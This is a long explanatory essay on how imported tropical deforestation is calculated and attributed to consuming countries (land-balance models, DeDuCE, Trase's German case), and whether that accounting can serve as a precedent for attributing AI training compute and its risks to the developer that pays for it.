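# Attributing AI training compute to the buyer: how far the accounting of deforestation in imports carries over

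## Background: counting harm by place or by purchase

Statisticians can attribute an environmental harm to the country where it happens or to the country whose people buy the resulting goods. For tropical deforestation, the two countries are often far apart. Artificial intelligence (AI) training now has a similar separation, with a company in one country paying to train a model on chips in another. If statisticians can attribute forest loss to the importers of the resulting food, perhaps they can also attribute computing power, and any risks that come with it, to its buyers.

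*How to measure a country's imported tropical deforestation risk*, a guide from Trase, a group that maps commodity supply chains, gives the example of soybeans grown on recently cleared land in Brazil, shipped to the Netherlands, and processed by a German firm for German consumers. In another example, the soy is fed to cattle, and leather from the cattle is sold in Germany. Counting by place attributes the deforestation to Brazil, where the forest was cleared, while counting by purchase attributes it to Germany, where the products are bought.

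The computing case is similar. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The accusation is hedged, but the general arrangement is ordinary. Washington restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms can use such chips remotely by renting time in data centres elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, describes them hurrying to reserve more. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article by the Chinese magazine *Caijing* on the growing risks of renting in South-East Asia, reports that data-centre insiders describe "train abroad, run at home"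 as a common compromise.

The route may be narrowing. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand face tighter American limits on advanced chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in the region of a temporary halt to shipments.

### Two kinds of account

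A territorial account is a tally that assigns a harm to the country where it physically occurs. A consumption-based account is a tally that assigns the same harm to the country where people finally use the resulting goods. Both come from the bookkeeping of greenhouse gases. Governments report to the United Nations climate convention on the territorial basis, which covers emissions "taking place within national (including administered) territories", in the definition that Owen (2026), in *Consumption-based accounts for the UK, 1990 to 2023*, quotes. The consumption-based figure starts from what a country's producers emit and corrects it for trade:

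consumption = production − exports + imports

Here "exports" and "imports" mean the emissions from making the traded goods. The import term is hard to measure because those emissions occurred in other countries. Researchers estimate it with an input-output model, a table of payments between industries and countries that lets them trace a harm through supply chains to final purchases. The British version that Owen describes has 112 sectors and divides the world into 11 regions.

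Interest in this second way of counting grew out of a worry about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries but not for developing ones. A factory could close in a country with a target and reopen in one without, and the first country could then import its goods. This movement of a regulated activity to a place or party that the rule does not reach is called leakage. *CO2 embodied in trade* presents consumption-based accounting as a response to that worry.

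There is some evidence for the suspicion that climate targets pushed industry abroad. *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008* (2011) covered 113 countries and 57 economic sectors. Over those years, emissions stabilised in developed countries and doubled in developing countries. The net transfer through trade, meaning emissions in developing countries from producing goods that developed countries consumed, minus the reverse, grew from 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is more than the Kyoto reductions. This does not prove the suspicion, which was about carbon-intensive goods. The study found a key role for manufacturing that uses relatively little energy, which probably moved for other reasons.

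Britain publishes figures by place, by purchase, and on a basis in between, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) calls the residence account. The residence account covers British people and British-registered firms wherever they operate. The last column below extends the scheme to AI and is not part of the official statistics.

| Account | Emissions it covers | UK total, 2023 (million tonnes CO2 equivalent) | Nearest counterpart for a training run |
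|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Everyone's, inside UK borders | 384 | Host state: the country where the data centre stands |
| Residence | Those of UK residents and UK-registered firms, anywhere | 480 | Home state: the country whose law governs the developer as a company |
| Consumption-based | Those behind goods and services that the UK consumes, wherever production happens | 699 | The countries of the people who use the finished model |

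The trends differ as well as the totals. Britain's territorial emissions fell 54% between 1990 and 2025, while its consumption-based emissions fell 24% between 1990 and 2023. ONS suggests that territorial emissions may have fallen faster because the economy shifted from manufacturing to services and relied more on imports. The idea that Britain moved its pollution abroad fits the years before 2008 much better than the years since. Emissions behind British imports rose 80% between 1996 and 2007, according to *Carbon footprint for the UK and England to 2022* (2025), an official statistical release. But Carbon Brief's *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low* (2026) points out that the carbon dioxide in imports has stayed roughly constant since about 2008, so rising imports have not cancelled the recent cuts at home.

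Neither the residence-based nor the consumption-based figure includes land use and forestry, so the British carbon footprint would leave out the Brazilian soy field. Deforestation therefore needs separate accounts, which measure embodied deforestation, the area of forest loss that a calculation assigns to a traded or consumed product.

### Training compute and the chain behind it

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from large amounts of data, before anyone puts it to use. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that stage. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Engineers also quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse.) The total depends on how many chips run, how fast, at what share of their top speed and for how long. Take, as an illustration,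 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Which compute to count is less settled than how to add it up. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long initial pass over the data, made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on later stages of training and on data that other models generate. Both can use a lot of compute, which current rules often leave out.

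Policymakers became interested in compute partly because it has tracked what models can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. It also cites scaling laws, the finding that basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size. These laws predict scores on the training task better than they predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

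The other attraction is practical. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent:

- It is detectable. A large training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes and fills a building the size of several football fields.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. A published algorithm, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy.
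- It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications.
- It has few suppliers. At the time of the paper one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the kind that most AI training uses.

These are mostly facts about hardware, which has a physical location. A satellite image can show a data centre but not whose model is training inside it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, because most AI development happens on rented chips, a regulator who knows where the chips are and who owns them still knows little about how they are used. One remedy they discuss is to make cloud companies, which rent out computing power, check who their customers are and report very large jobs. The properties that make compute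 governable are therefore easiest to use in a count by territory, since a count by purchase also needs the cloud companies' customer records.

Those records would have to cover a long supply chain. Nvidia designs a chip and TSMC makes it. A data-centre owner, often a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, installs it. A developer trains a model on it, and the final user, a person or an organisation, uses the model's outputs. "Buyer" here means the developer that commissions and pays for a training run, whether or not it owns the chips.

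Under that definition the buyer has no obvious place in the carbon accounts. Owen sorts industries by who owns them, where they are and who consumes their products. A foreign-owned plant appears only in Britain's territorial account if it is in Britain and makes goods for foreigners, and only in Britain's consumption-based account if it is abroad and makes goods for Britons. A developer that rents chips neither owns the plant nor is the final consumer. Its position is closer to that of the mill that turns soy into cattle feed. A strict consumption-based account would attribute the harm to whoever bought the leather, not the mill, and to whoever uses the chatbot, not the developer.

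Data-centre capacity is also a poor measure of training. Most AI compute goes into running finished models, according to Sastry and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that three of the best-known developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

### Three meanings of "attribute"

Attributing a harm to Germany can mean recording it under Germany in a statistical table. It can also mean claiming that Germans caused it, so that less of it would have happened without them, or that Germany should take responsibility for it by paying, changing its behaviour or accepting a rule.

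Writers on trade accounts move between these meanings with little warning. Trase describes a method that can "attribute" soy deforestation to German leather consumption, and shortly afterwards writes that German consumption "has driven the deforestation". Our World in Data's *Carbon emissions from deforestation* heads a table of trade-adjusted emissions with the question of how much each country is "responsible for". *CO2 embodied in trade* goes furthest and makes the moral claim part of the method, describing consumption-based accounting as holding the final consumer accountable. *Material flows accounting for Scotland shows the merits of a circular economy* similarly links territorial accounts to "producer responsibility" and consumption-based accounts to "consumer responsibility".

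These meanings do not always apply together. Trase cannot trace individual shipments beyond the first country of import, so when it adjusts for re-exports, it divides the Brazilian deforestation attributed to the Netherlands among later buyers in proportion to how much they bought. A German mill whose beans all came from old farmland is still assigned a share of the clearing. Conversely, a government may have to answer for illegal clearing that it neither ordered nor wanted, because policing the forest was its job.

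With compute the gap may be wider. Suppose a developer rents those 10,000 chips in Malaysia for 100 days. The ledger entry is simple, but it is harder to say what the developer caused. When chips are scarce, another customer would probably have rented them, so the developer caused this model to exist but perhaps not the computing to happen. Whether the developer should answer for the model could also depend on things no compute ledger records, such as how well the developer tested it before release.

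### The argument in five premises

The case for assigning compute to its buyer runs as follows.

1. Consumers who import farm products drive deforestation in the countries that produce them.
2. Trade accounts measure how much of it each importing country drives.
3. Training compute, like soy, has an identifiable buyer and a recorded flow.
4. Risk follows compute as forest loss follows hectares.
5. The buyer is the right party to answer for that risk.

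Conclusion: training compute and its risks belong to the buyer, wherever the chips run.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no published work appears to make all of it. The premises about forests restate, a little more bluntly, what Trase and Our World in Data write. The premises about compute draw on Sastry and colleagues, who use an analogy with uranium rather than deforestation and do not conclude that risk belongs to the buyer. The inference that the buyer is answerable extends the idea of consumer responsibility from carbon to chips.

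The forest premises serve only as a precedent, so whether they are true or false does not settle whether the buyer of compute is the right party to charge. They are also weaker than they look. Our World in Data, summarising a 2019 study by Florence Pendrill and colleagues, attributes only 29% of tropical deforestation emissions to international trade and the other 71% to demand in the producing countries. Even the 29% is a count of flows, which does not show what would have happened without the importers. Measurements also vary with the method. Trase's full consumption-based figure for Germany is more than double the one it gets from trade records, and Trase regards the approaches as equally valid.

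Flows of compute may not be recorded either. A trained model can leave Thailand as a file, so customs officers can't weigh it as they would a shipment of soy. Even chips are hard to trace through billing records. Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but more than 99% of the chips billed there go elsewhere, according to the *Caijing* article on 华尔街见闻.

The analogy depends most on comparing risk with forest loss. Clearing a hectare of forest is itself a harm, whereas a FLOP is an input that harms nobody until someone uses the model. Sastry and colleagues call compute a good high-level proxy for the risk of the most capable general-purpose models, but they also warn that narrow models can be dangerous with little compute.

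Measurement cannot settle whether the buyer should be held responsible for a training run. Even a complete record of who paid for each run would not settle whether the data-centre owner who took the money, or the host state that allowed the data centre to be built, should also be held responsible.

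## How deforestation embodied in imports is calculated

Researchers have to calculate the deforestation embodied in imports because nobody observes it directly. Satellites record forest loss and customs offices record imports such as soybeans, and researchers estimate how much of the loss to attribute to those imports. The deforestation accounts are only as good a precedent for attributing AI training compute as this calculation is sound, and a fair amount of it relies on rules adopted because data were missing.

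Much of the current work builds on a method for the tropics and subtropics that Pendrill, Persson and colleagues published in *Deforestation displaced* (2019). They wanted to know whether countries' forests are growing back partly because those countries import food from land that other countries cleared. They needed a deforestation figure for every country and every major crop, but there were no maps for most of them.

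### From lost forest to crops

The calculation starts with satellite images. Pendrill and colleagues used a dataset by Hansen and colleagues that divides the land into pixels about 30 metres across and gives the year in which each one lost all its tree cover. They treated a pixel as forest if tree canopy covered at least 25% of it in 2000. Harvesting a plantation looks the same in this data as clearing rainforest, so they limited the analysis to 156 mainly tropical and subtropical countries, where farms mostly expand into native vegetation. They also excluded loss inside existing plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia.

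The dataset does not show what replaced the trees. To estimate this, a land-balance model combines the forest data with land-use statistics, mostly from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The model assumes that cropland expands first into pasture, up to the area of pasture lost, and only then into forest. It also assumes that pasture and tree plantations expand mainly into forest.

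Let F be the forest loss in a year, P the expansion of pasture and W the expansion of plantations. C is the expansion of cropland minus the area of pasture lost, or zero if that comes out negative. Then

loss assigned to cropland = the smaller of C and F × C ÷ (C + P + W)

The formulas for pasture and plantations are the same, except that P or W replaces the standalone C and the C in the numerator.

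Suppose a country loses 80,000 hectares (ha) of forest in a year. Its farmers add 45,000 ha of cropland while 15,000 ha of pasture disappear, so C is 45,000 − 15,000 = 30,000 ha. Elsewhere in the country, pasture expands by 50,000 ha and plantations by 20,000 ha. Cropland makes up 30% of the 100,000 ha of expansion, so it is assigned 30% of the forest loss, or 24,000 ha. Pasture is assigned 40,000 ha and plantations 16,000 ha.

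Farmland in this country expanded by 20,000 ha more than the area of forest lost, so some of the new farmland must have replaced other land, such as scrub. The model does not include data on which land use replaced that land, so it spreads the shortfall evenly. If all the new pasture had replaced forest, the correct figure for pasture would be 50,000 ha.

The cap matters when forest loss exceeds the combined expansion of cropland, pasture and plantations. Suppose the same country had lost 150,000 ha of forest. Cropland's 30% share would be 45,000 ha, but cropland grew by only 30,000 ha net, so the model assigns it 30,000 ha. Pasture and plantations also reach their caps, leaving 50,000 ha unassigned. Unassigned loss is common in practice. Pendrill and colleagues could not assign 38% of the forest loss they studied, and they attributed most of that to logging and natural causes such as fire.

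Subtracting the lost pasture also affects which buyers the deforestation is attributed to. In much of tropical America, soy farmers take over cattle pasture, and ranchers move on and clear forest. The model then assigns the clearing to beef, which correctly describes how the cleared land is used. But West, Rabeschini and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of these methods, *The global deforestation footprint of agriculture and forestry*, that soy grown for export has helped push Brazilian pasture into native ecosystems, while the beef that puts Brazil at the top of the rankings is eaten in Brazil. A foreign soy buyer can therefore cause clearing that the account assigns to a Brazilian household.

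When the model uses national totals, it sometimes misses the cause of forest loss. Cattle ranching has been the main driver in Australia, but the country's total pasture area shrank, so the model assigns the loss to plantations. Pendrill and colleagues reduced this problem in Brazil and Indonesia, where it would have distorted the results most, by running the model separately for 558 Brazilian districts and 34 Indonesian provinces. The two countries together accounted for 40% of tropical forest loss. This approach attributed more loss to Brazilian soy and less to Indonesian rice than national figures would have.

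The next step divides cropland's share among crops, again in proportion to growth:

loss assigned to a crop = loss assigned to cropland × (that crop's expansion ÷ the expansion of all crops)

If soy makes up half of the crop expansion in the invented country, the method assigns it half of the 24,000 ha of deforestation, or 12,000 ha, without checking whether soy grows on those hectares. Two crops that expanded by the same area in the same region get the same share, even if one expanded entirely on old farmland and the other entirely into forest.

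### From a clearing to a tonne

Farmers rarely harvest soy in the year the forest is cleared. Pendrill and colleagues therefore averaged the changes in farmed area over the three years after each forest loss, based on field evidence on soy in Brazil and oil palm in South-East Asia.

Once the land is in use, it goes on producing for years. Charging the whole clearing to the first harvest would make that harvest look dreadful and the next one spotless. The authors therefore amortise the clearing, which means spreading a one-time event over the later years of output that depend on it:

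embodied deforestation in a year = loss assigned over the previous T years ÷ T

They set T at five years. If the invented country clears 12,000 ha for soy only once, 2,400 ha a year is attributed to its soy for five years. With a harvest of 2.4 million tonnes a year, that is 0.001 ha, or ten square metres, per tonne. If the country cleared 12,000 ha every year, the overlapping shares from five years of clearing would add up to 12,000 ha a year.

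From the sixth year, soy from the land is assigned no deforestation, although nothing happens to the land at the end of the fifth. Five years is a convention, and Pendrill and colleagues chose a fairly short period partly to have a longer series of years to analyse. They also tried periods of one and ten years, and found little overall difference between five and ten. The choice matters more for a single clearing. A one-year period would assign 0.005 ha to each tonne for one year, and a ten-year period would assign 0.0005 ha to each tonne for a decade. The total would still be 12,000 ha, but it would be assigned to different buyers. A training run is also a one-time event followed by a period of use, so anyone who wanted to spread its compute over the model's later users would have to choose a period too.

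Pendrill and colleagues used a physical trade model, which follows goods by weight, to get from tonnes to importing countries. The model draws on FAO records of trade between pairs of countries in about 400 farm and forestry products. It converts processed goods back into the crops they came from, so a shipment of pasta becomes a quantity of wheat. The conversion uses carbon content to avoid counting a crop more than once when it is processed into several products. The model also traces animal feed into traded meat. It excludes highly processed food such as frozen pizza, for which the FAO has no trade data.

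The account then divides the deforestation among countries in proportion to the tonnes they consume. If a country consumes a tenth of another country's soy, it is assigned a tenth of the deforestation attributed to that soy. An importer that buys 1 million tonnes from the invented country takes on 1,000 ha of deforestation. If it re-exports 400,000 tonnes, it passes on 400 ha and keeps 600 ha.

That split holds only if the importer grows no soy itself. Suppose it also harvests 1 million tonnes from fields that have been farmland for generations. The trade model assumes that a country's exports and its own consumption contain the same mix of imports and home production. Half of the 400,000 exported tonnes would then count as imported soy, so the country would pass on 200 ha of deforestation and keep 800. Its traders may have exported only imported beans, but the trade statistics do not show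 which beans went where.

### What DeDuCE changed

In *Global patterns of commodity-driven deforestation and associated carbon emissions*, Singh and Persson (2026) rebuilt the first half of this calculation. Their model, DeDuCE (Deforestation Driver and Carbon Emissions), covers 179 countries and 184 commodities from 2001 to 2022. The newest release of the data, *Commodity-driven deforestation, associated carbon emissions and trade 2001-2023*, adds 2023.

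The main change is that DeDuCE uses maps wherever it can. It compares satellite data on tree loss with maps of what is on the land afterwards, starting with the most specific maps. If a crop map shows soy or cocoa on a pixel that lost its trees, the model assigns the pixel to that crop. Otherwise, it uses maps of cropland, pasture or plantations, and then a coarse map of the dominant cause of forest loss in the area. It applies the land-balance rule to whatever is left. A global map of plantations helps the model distinguish the felling of natural forest from routine harvesting, so DeDuCE can cover regions outside the tropics.

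DeDuCE checks for farmland before it checks for burning, so it counts forest that ranchers burn to make pasture as cleared for pasture. It excludes forest lost to wildfire if the land is not farmed afterward.

*What is the DeDuCE model?*, an explanatory note for users of the data, describes the attribution as predominantly spatial. This description is fair for broad land uses but somewhat overstated for individual crops. Singh and Persson report using maps of specific commodities for only 12–15% of the deforestation they attribute, maps of broad land uses such as pasture for another 30–35%, and a blend of maps and statistics for the remaining 50–58%. They advise readers to treat the blended figures as a measure of the risk that a crop is linked to the clearing.

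Each estimate also has a score from 0 to 1 for how detailed and reliable its source data are. Indonesian palm oil scores 0.93 and cassava from the Democratic Republic of Congo scores 0.24. A low-scoring estimate can still be right by luck.

### Which steps rest on measurement

Singh and Persson reran DeDuCE with different settings, which gives some idea of how much each assumption matters. The last column of the table below comes from those tests, except in the rows on amortisation and trade.

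| Step | Measured or reported | Assumed | Effect of changing the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding forest loss | Tree cover, by satellite | 25% canopy cover makes a forest | −30% at a 75% threshold, +7% at 10% |
| Assigning it to land uses | Land-use maps in some regions, official statistics elsewhere | Where maps are missing, land uses took forest in proportion to their growth | +86% worldwide if statistics replace all the maps |
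| Assigning it to crops | Harvested area, and maps of a few crops | Where maps are missing, crops share the loss in proportion to their growth | +152% for Brazilian soy in the same test |
| Matching a clearing to a later farm | Annual land-use maps in some countries | A fixed waiting period | −10% in those countries if the period is one year |
| Amortisation | Nothing | Five years | Moves hectares between years, total unchanged |
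| Assigning it to importers | Trade between countries | Every tonne from a producing area carries the same hectares | Depends on where each importer really buys |

The 86% overstates the error in the original study, because Pendrill and colleagues left out most of the temperate and northern forests, where routine logging inflates the count. The soy result is more troubling, because soy is one of the most heavily traded crops and its estimate got worse with more data. When Singh and Persson added the coarse map of dominant causes to the statistical version, the worldwide error fell from 86% to 41%, but the error for Brazilian soy rose from 152% to 235%. By contrast, the estimate for Ivorian cocoa without the maps was 29% too low.

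DeDuCE assumes that cropland expands into pasture before it expands into forest. Letting cropland expand straight into forest instead changes the worldwide total by only 0.2%. The effect may be this small because maps now settle many of the cases where the assumption would have mattered most. The 0.2% figure also doesn't measure how much forest loss shifts between soy and beef, since moving a hectare from one to the other leaves the total unchanged.

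Estimates differ even more between research groups because their definitions differ. West and colleagues compared DeDuCE with an approach that assigns each large grid cell to a single dominant cause. For the same 18 countries in 2015, excluding forestry, that approach gave a combined footprint of 5.8 million ha, while DeDuCE gave 2.7 million. Most of the difference arises because the grid-cell approach counts temporary forest loss as permanent. For French consumption of palm oil, West and colleagues report three estimates from one study, of 318, 1,527 and 7,450 ha a year, which differ only in the deforestation data used. DeDuCE gives 4,723 ha a year.

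When Singh and Persson or Trase assign hectares of deforestation to an importing country, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the part of the calculation that covers what happens before export.

### Where to stop following the goods: the German case

Once the hectares of deforestation per tonne are known, an accountant still has to decide how far along the supply chain to follow the goods. Trase describes three boundaries and applied all of them to Germany for 2016–2018, in work for the German government. Trase's *Germany prepares for EU law on deforestation-free imports* gives the first and last totals below, and the middle one follows from the 21% difference it reports.

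| Boundary | What it assigns to Germany | Deforestation, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trade | Commodities that arrive straight from the producing country | 58,500 ha |
| Re-export-adjusted trade | The same, plus arrivals through other countries, minus what Germany sends on | About 46,000 ha |
| Full consumption | Everything Germans finally buy, including manufactured goods | 138,000 ha |

Direct trade is the easiest to calculate, and it identifies the imports that a German company or ministry can influence most. But it also assigns countries the deforestation embodied in goods that only pass through them. The Netherlands has a much higher figure for direct imports than for its total consumption, which Trase's *Key sources of deforestation risk for Europe revealed* attributes to the port of Rotterdam.

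Adjusting for re-exports corrects this, raising or lowering a country's figure depending on its place in the trade network. Germany's figure falls because it re-exports more than it receives indirectly. Britain's rises from 10,800 to 12,000 ha a year, according to Trase's factsheet *United Kingdom*. The drawback is that the adjustment relies on the proportional mixing described above. It also leaves some trade with an unknown origin, so the adjusted total may be too low.

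Neither boundary includes leather from soy-fed cattle, because no trade record links the leather to a soy field. The full-consumption account covers such goods by using an input-output model, which tracks payments instead of shipments.

Each industry in the model buys inputs from others. Suppose €1 of car seats requires €0.30 of leather, €1 of leather requires €0.50 of cattle, and €1 of cattle requires €0.20 of soy. Multiplying these amounts gives €0.03 of soy per €1 of seats. If soy costs €400 a tonne and each tonne is assigned 0.001 ha of deforestation, as in the invented country, then €1 million of seats requires €30,000 of soy, which is 75 tonnes and 0.075 ha of deforestation.

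A real economy has a vast number of such chains, many of them circular (farms buy machinery, and machinery makers' canteens buy food). Matrix algebra adds them all up at once:

footprint = d × (I − A)⁻¹ × y

Here y lists a country's final purchases, A holds the inputs each industry needs per euro of output, I is the identity matrix, and d gives hectares of deforestation per euro of output. The inverted matrix gives the total output every industry must produce, directly and through its suppliers, for each euro of final purchases.

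Because the model assigns hectares in proportion to spending, prices affect the result. If two buyers each take half of a harvest but one pays twice as much per tonne, a physical model splits the deforestation equally, while a monetary model assigns two thirds of it to the buyer who paid more. The model's industry categories are also broad. Trase notes that oil palm, soybeans and rapeseed can be grouped in a single category, "oilseeds", so the model does not separate buyers of soy from buyers of palm oil. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) have built a hybrid model that tracks individual commodities by weight as far as the records allow and uses monetary values after that.

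Germany's total under full consumption is about three times the re-export-adjusted one because Germany is a net importer of deforestation in highly processed goods. The size of that gap varies with the data used. In the figures West and colleagues tabulate for 2005–2015, Germany's full-consumption total is only about a third above the trade-based estimate with DeDuCE data, and about two thirds above it with land-balance data. The trend also depends on the accounting boundary. Trase found that German exposure appeared to fall when measured by either kind of trade but stayed constant when measured by full consumption.

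West and colleagues found that, across all the countries they compared, the trade model mattered less than the choices about forest loss and crops. DeDuCE totals based on physical trade came to about 92% of those based on full consumption. But the share of a country's deforestation attributed to exports, which matters most to an argument about importers, can differ much more. One combination of data and model puts this share at 12% for Indonesia and another puts it at 57%. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, the same two combinations give 30% and 3%. West and colleagues attribute these differences to the consumption models.

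Each of the three boundaries suits a different use, but someone who wants to send Germany a bill would still have to pick one.

### What an average hides

All three boundaries rely on a national average that hides regional differences in deforestation, and no trade model can fix this. In the invented country, every tonne of soy carries 0.001 ha because the account divides one year's deforestation by one year's national harvest. Suppose all the clearing took place in the north, which grows 600,000 of the 2.4 million tonnes. A regional account would put 0.004 ha on each northern tonne and nothing on each southern one. An importer that bought its million tonnes entirely in the south would then be assigned no deforestation, whereas the national average assigns it 1,000 ha wherever it buys. A competitor that buys only in the north is assigned a quarter as much under the national average as it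 would be under the regional account.

Real deforestation is about this uneven. Trase's *Brazilian soy exports and deforestation* reports that 370 of Brazil's 2,525 soy-growing municipalities accounted for 95% of the deforestation and other land conversion for soy between 2017 and 2022. In 2020, Brazilian beef exported to China was linked to 0.28 ha of deforestation per tonne and beef exported to the European Union to 0.15 ha, according to subnational data that West and colleagues cite. China's figure was higher because more of its beef came from the Amazon. A national average would have given both buyers the same figure. The total for Brazilian beef exports to China that year is 370,407 ha in Trase and 144,497 ha in DeDuCE. They differ partly because they use different forest data and partly because Trase stops at the first country of import, while DeDuCE follows re-exports.

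Trase gets its finer detail by combining shipping, customs and tax records with information on who owns which silos and processing plants. Where records are incomplete, it models the likely route from the cost or duration of transport. So even the link between a cargo and a municipality is partly an estimate, and it depends on records that can become unavailable. SEI's *Brazilian soy exports and deforestation* reports difficulty linking all exports to municipalities for 2020–2022, mainly because of missing trade data and poor information on who owned the facilities.

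Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) have published a worldwide grid of consumption-based deforestation emissions with cells one kilometre across, but the trade data behind it are still national. So the grid can show that a particular square kilometre lost its forest, but not whether a German, Chinese or Brazilian firm bought what was then grown there.

Within a municipality, these accounts still average across farms, because a farm that cleared forest last year and one that has grown soy for decades may deliver to the same silo. None of the accounts traces a shipment to a plot of land. The European Union's deforestation regulation requires importers to give the plot's location, and West and colleagues accept that trade modelling cannot replace that information.

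## Whether importing consumers drive deforestation

Researchers can use trade accounts to estimate how much of a country's deforestation is embodied in its exports, though not to trace a shipment to a plot of land. The exported share is usually less than half, and most of the clearing that researchers can link to a product serves domestic buyers.

In *Deforestation displaced*, Pendrill and colleagues linked 26% of the deforestation embodied in farm and forestry products to foreign demand, on average over 2005–2013. That share applies only to the forest loss they could assign to a land use, which was 62% of the total, so exports accounted for about 16% of all the forest loss they studied.

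### Why estimates of the traded share differ

Other estimates range from a fifth to almost two fifths. TABLE, a food systems research platform, summarises a second 2019 study by Pendrill's group, which divided up carbon emissions instead of hectares. *Disentangling the numbers behind agriculture-driven tropical deforestation* (Pendrill, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for 87 tropical and subtropical countries. Singh and Persson made a worldwide estimate for 2022 by combining DeDuCE with a physical trade model.

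| Estimate | Period and area | What it divides | Trade model | Share linked to foreign demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendrill and colleagues, 2019 | 2005–2013, tropics and subtropics | Hectares cleared for crops, pasture and tree plantations | Physical | 26% |
| Emissions study, in TABLE | 2010–2014, tropics | Carbon dioxide from the same land uses | More than one | 29–39% |
| Pendrill and colleagues, 2022 | 2011–2015, 87 countries | Hectares that became farmland | Physical | 20–25% |
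| The same review | The same | The same | Input-output | About 35% |
| Singh and Persson | 2022, world | Hectares cleared for agriculture | Physical | About 30% |

The choice of trade model explains much of the range. The two figures in the 2022 review use the same deforestation data but differ by 10 to 15 percentage points because only the input-output model traces crops and cattle into highly processed goods.

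Counting carbon also seems to raise the share linked to exports, probably because it gives more weight to South-East Asia. Exports accounted for 44–49% of deforestation emissions in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 23–34% in Latin America and 9–32% in Africa. Much of the forest that farmers clear in South-East Asia stands on peat, which can release carbon dioxide for decades after they drain it.

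The 30% for 2022 does not show that trade has become more important, since DeDuCE assigns forest loss to products differently from the earlier studies and covers the whole world. *What is the DeDuCE model?* also warns against drawing policy conclusions from trends in the last few years of the data, especially 2021 and 2022, when fewer maps were available.

The newest release, *Commodity-driven deforestation, associated carbon emissions and trade 2001-2023*, includes trade data for 2005–2023. In *How much deforestation is your country importing through trade?*, Ritchie used Singh and Persson's data to chart each country's flows and found that about three quarters of deforestation serves domestic markets. Britain's imported deforestation has fallen by roughly two thirds since the early 2000s. It has fallen similarly in France and Germany, but not in the United States.

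Beef keeps the traded share low. Cattle pasture accounted for more than 40% of the deforestation that Pendrill and colleagues attributed in 2019, and only 11% of this pasture-related deforestation was for export. Brazil was by far the largest consumer of embodied deforestation, in total and per person.

Hoang and Kanemoto (2021), in *Mapping the deforestation footprint of nations reveals growing threat to tropical forests*, estimated footprints per person by combining satellite data with an input-output model for 2001–2015. They linked consumption in the G7, a group of seven rich economies, to the loss of 3.9 trees per person per year. That number is probably too high as a measure of deforestation, because it comes from the grid-cell approach, which West and colleagues found counts temporary loss as permanent.

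Pendrill and colleagues, who left out most northern forests, estimated that the average European consumed about 6 square metres of embodied deforestation a year and the average American about 2. The figure was 9 square metres for Africa and 1 for China and India, although China and India were among the four largest importers in total.

### Clearing that never becomes a farm

All these shares leave out clearing that produces nothing to sell, since importers can only buy what a farm produces. A good deal of cleared land produces little or nothing.

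In a 2022 review, Pendrill and colleagues estimate that 90–99% of tropical deforestation in 2011–2015 happened in landscapes where agriculture was the dominant cause of tree loss, but that only 45–65% of the total led to productive farmland within a few years. They offer these figures in place of the common claim by governments and campaigners that agriculture drives 80% of tropical deforestation, which they trace to a 2012 inventory of what countries reported.

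The higher range comes from a map that assigns each 10-kilometre grid cell one dominant cause. The reviewers corrected the map for existing plantations and for farmers who rotate between fields. This range includes some clearing by loggers or builders in mainly agricultural areas, but the reviewers argue that agriculture usually contributes to this clearing too, for example when a company logs land in the hope of farming it later. The lower range comes from the land-balance model, which gives 4.3 million ha of new farmland a year on cleared forest. That is 45–65% of total deforestation, which was between 6.5 and 9.5 million ha a year.

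The review gives several reasons why people clear forest and then don't farm it:

- Speculators clear public or disputed land because they expect a new road or a change in the law to make it valuable.
- In some countries, clearing or using land strengthens a legal claim to it.
- Farmers clear land during a crop boom and abandon their plans when prices fall.
- The soil turns out to be poor, or the farm fails for other reasons.
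- Fires that farmers light on existing fields spread into the forest.

Missing data may explain part of the gap. Some countries update their farm statistics slowly or miss small farms, so some land that seems unused may be growing food. Singh and Persson used better maps and found a smaller gap. Of the 130 million ha of agriculture-driven deforestation in tropical countries between 2001 and 2022, they could not link about 25 million ha to any product, or roughly a fifth instead of a third to a half.

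But their estimate could be too low, because it counts pasture as production no matter how few cattle graze on it. According to the 2022 review, speculators in the Brazilian Amazon typically keep a few animals on cleared land and often abandon it fairly soon. Deforestation accounting would attribute all of that clearing to the consumers of beef from those few animals.

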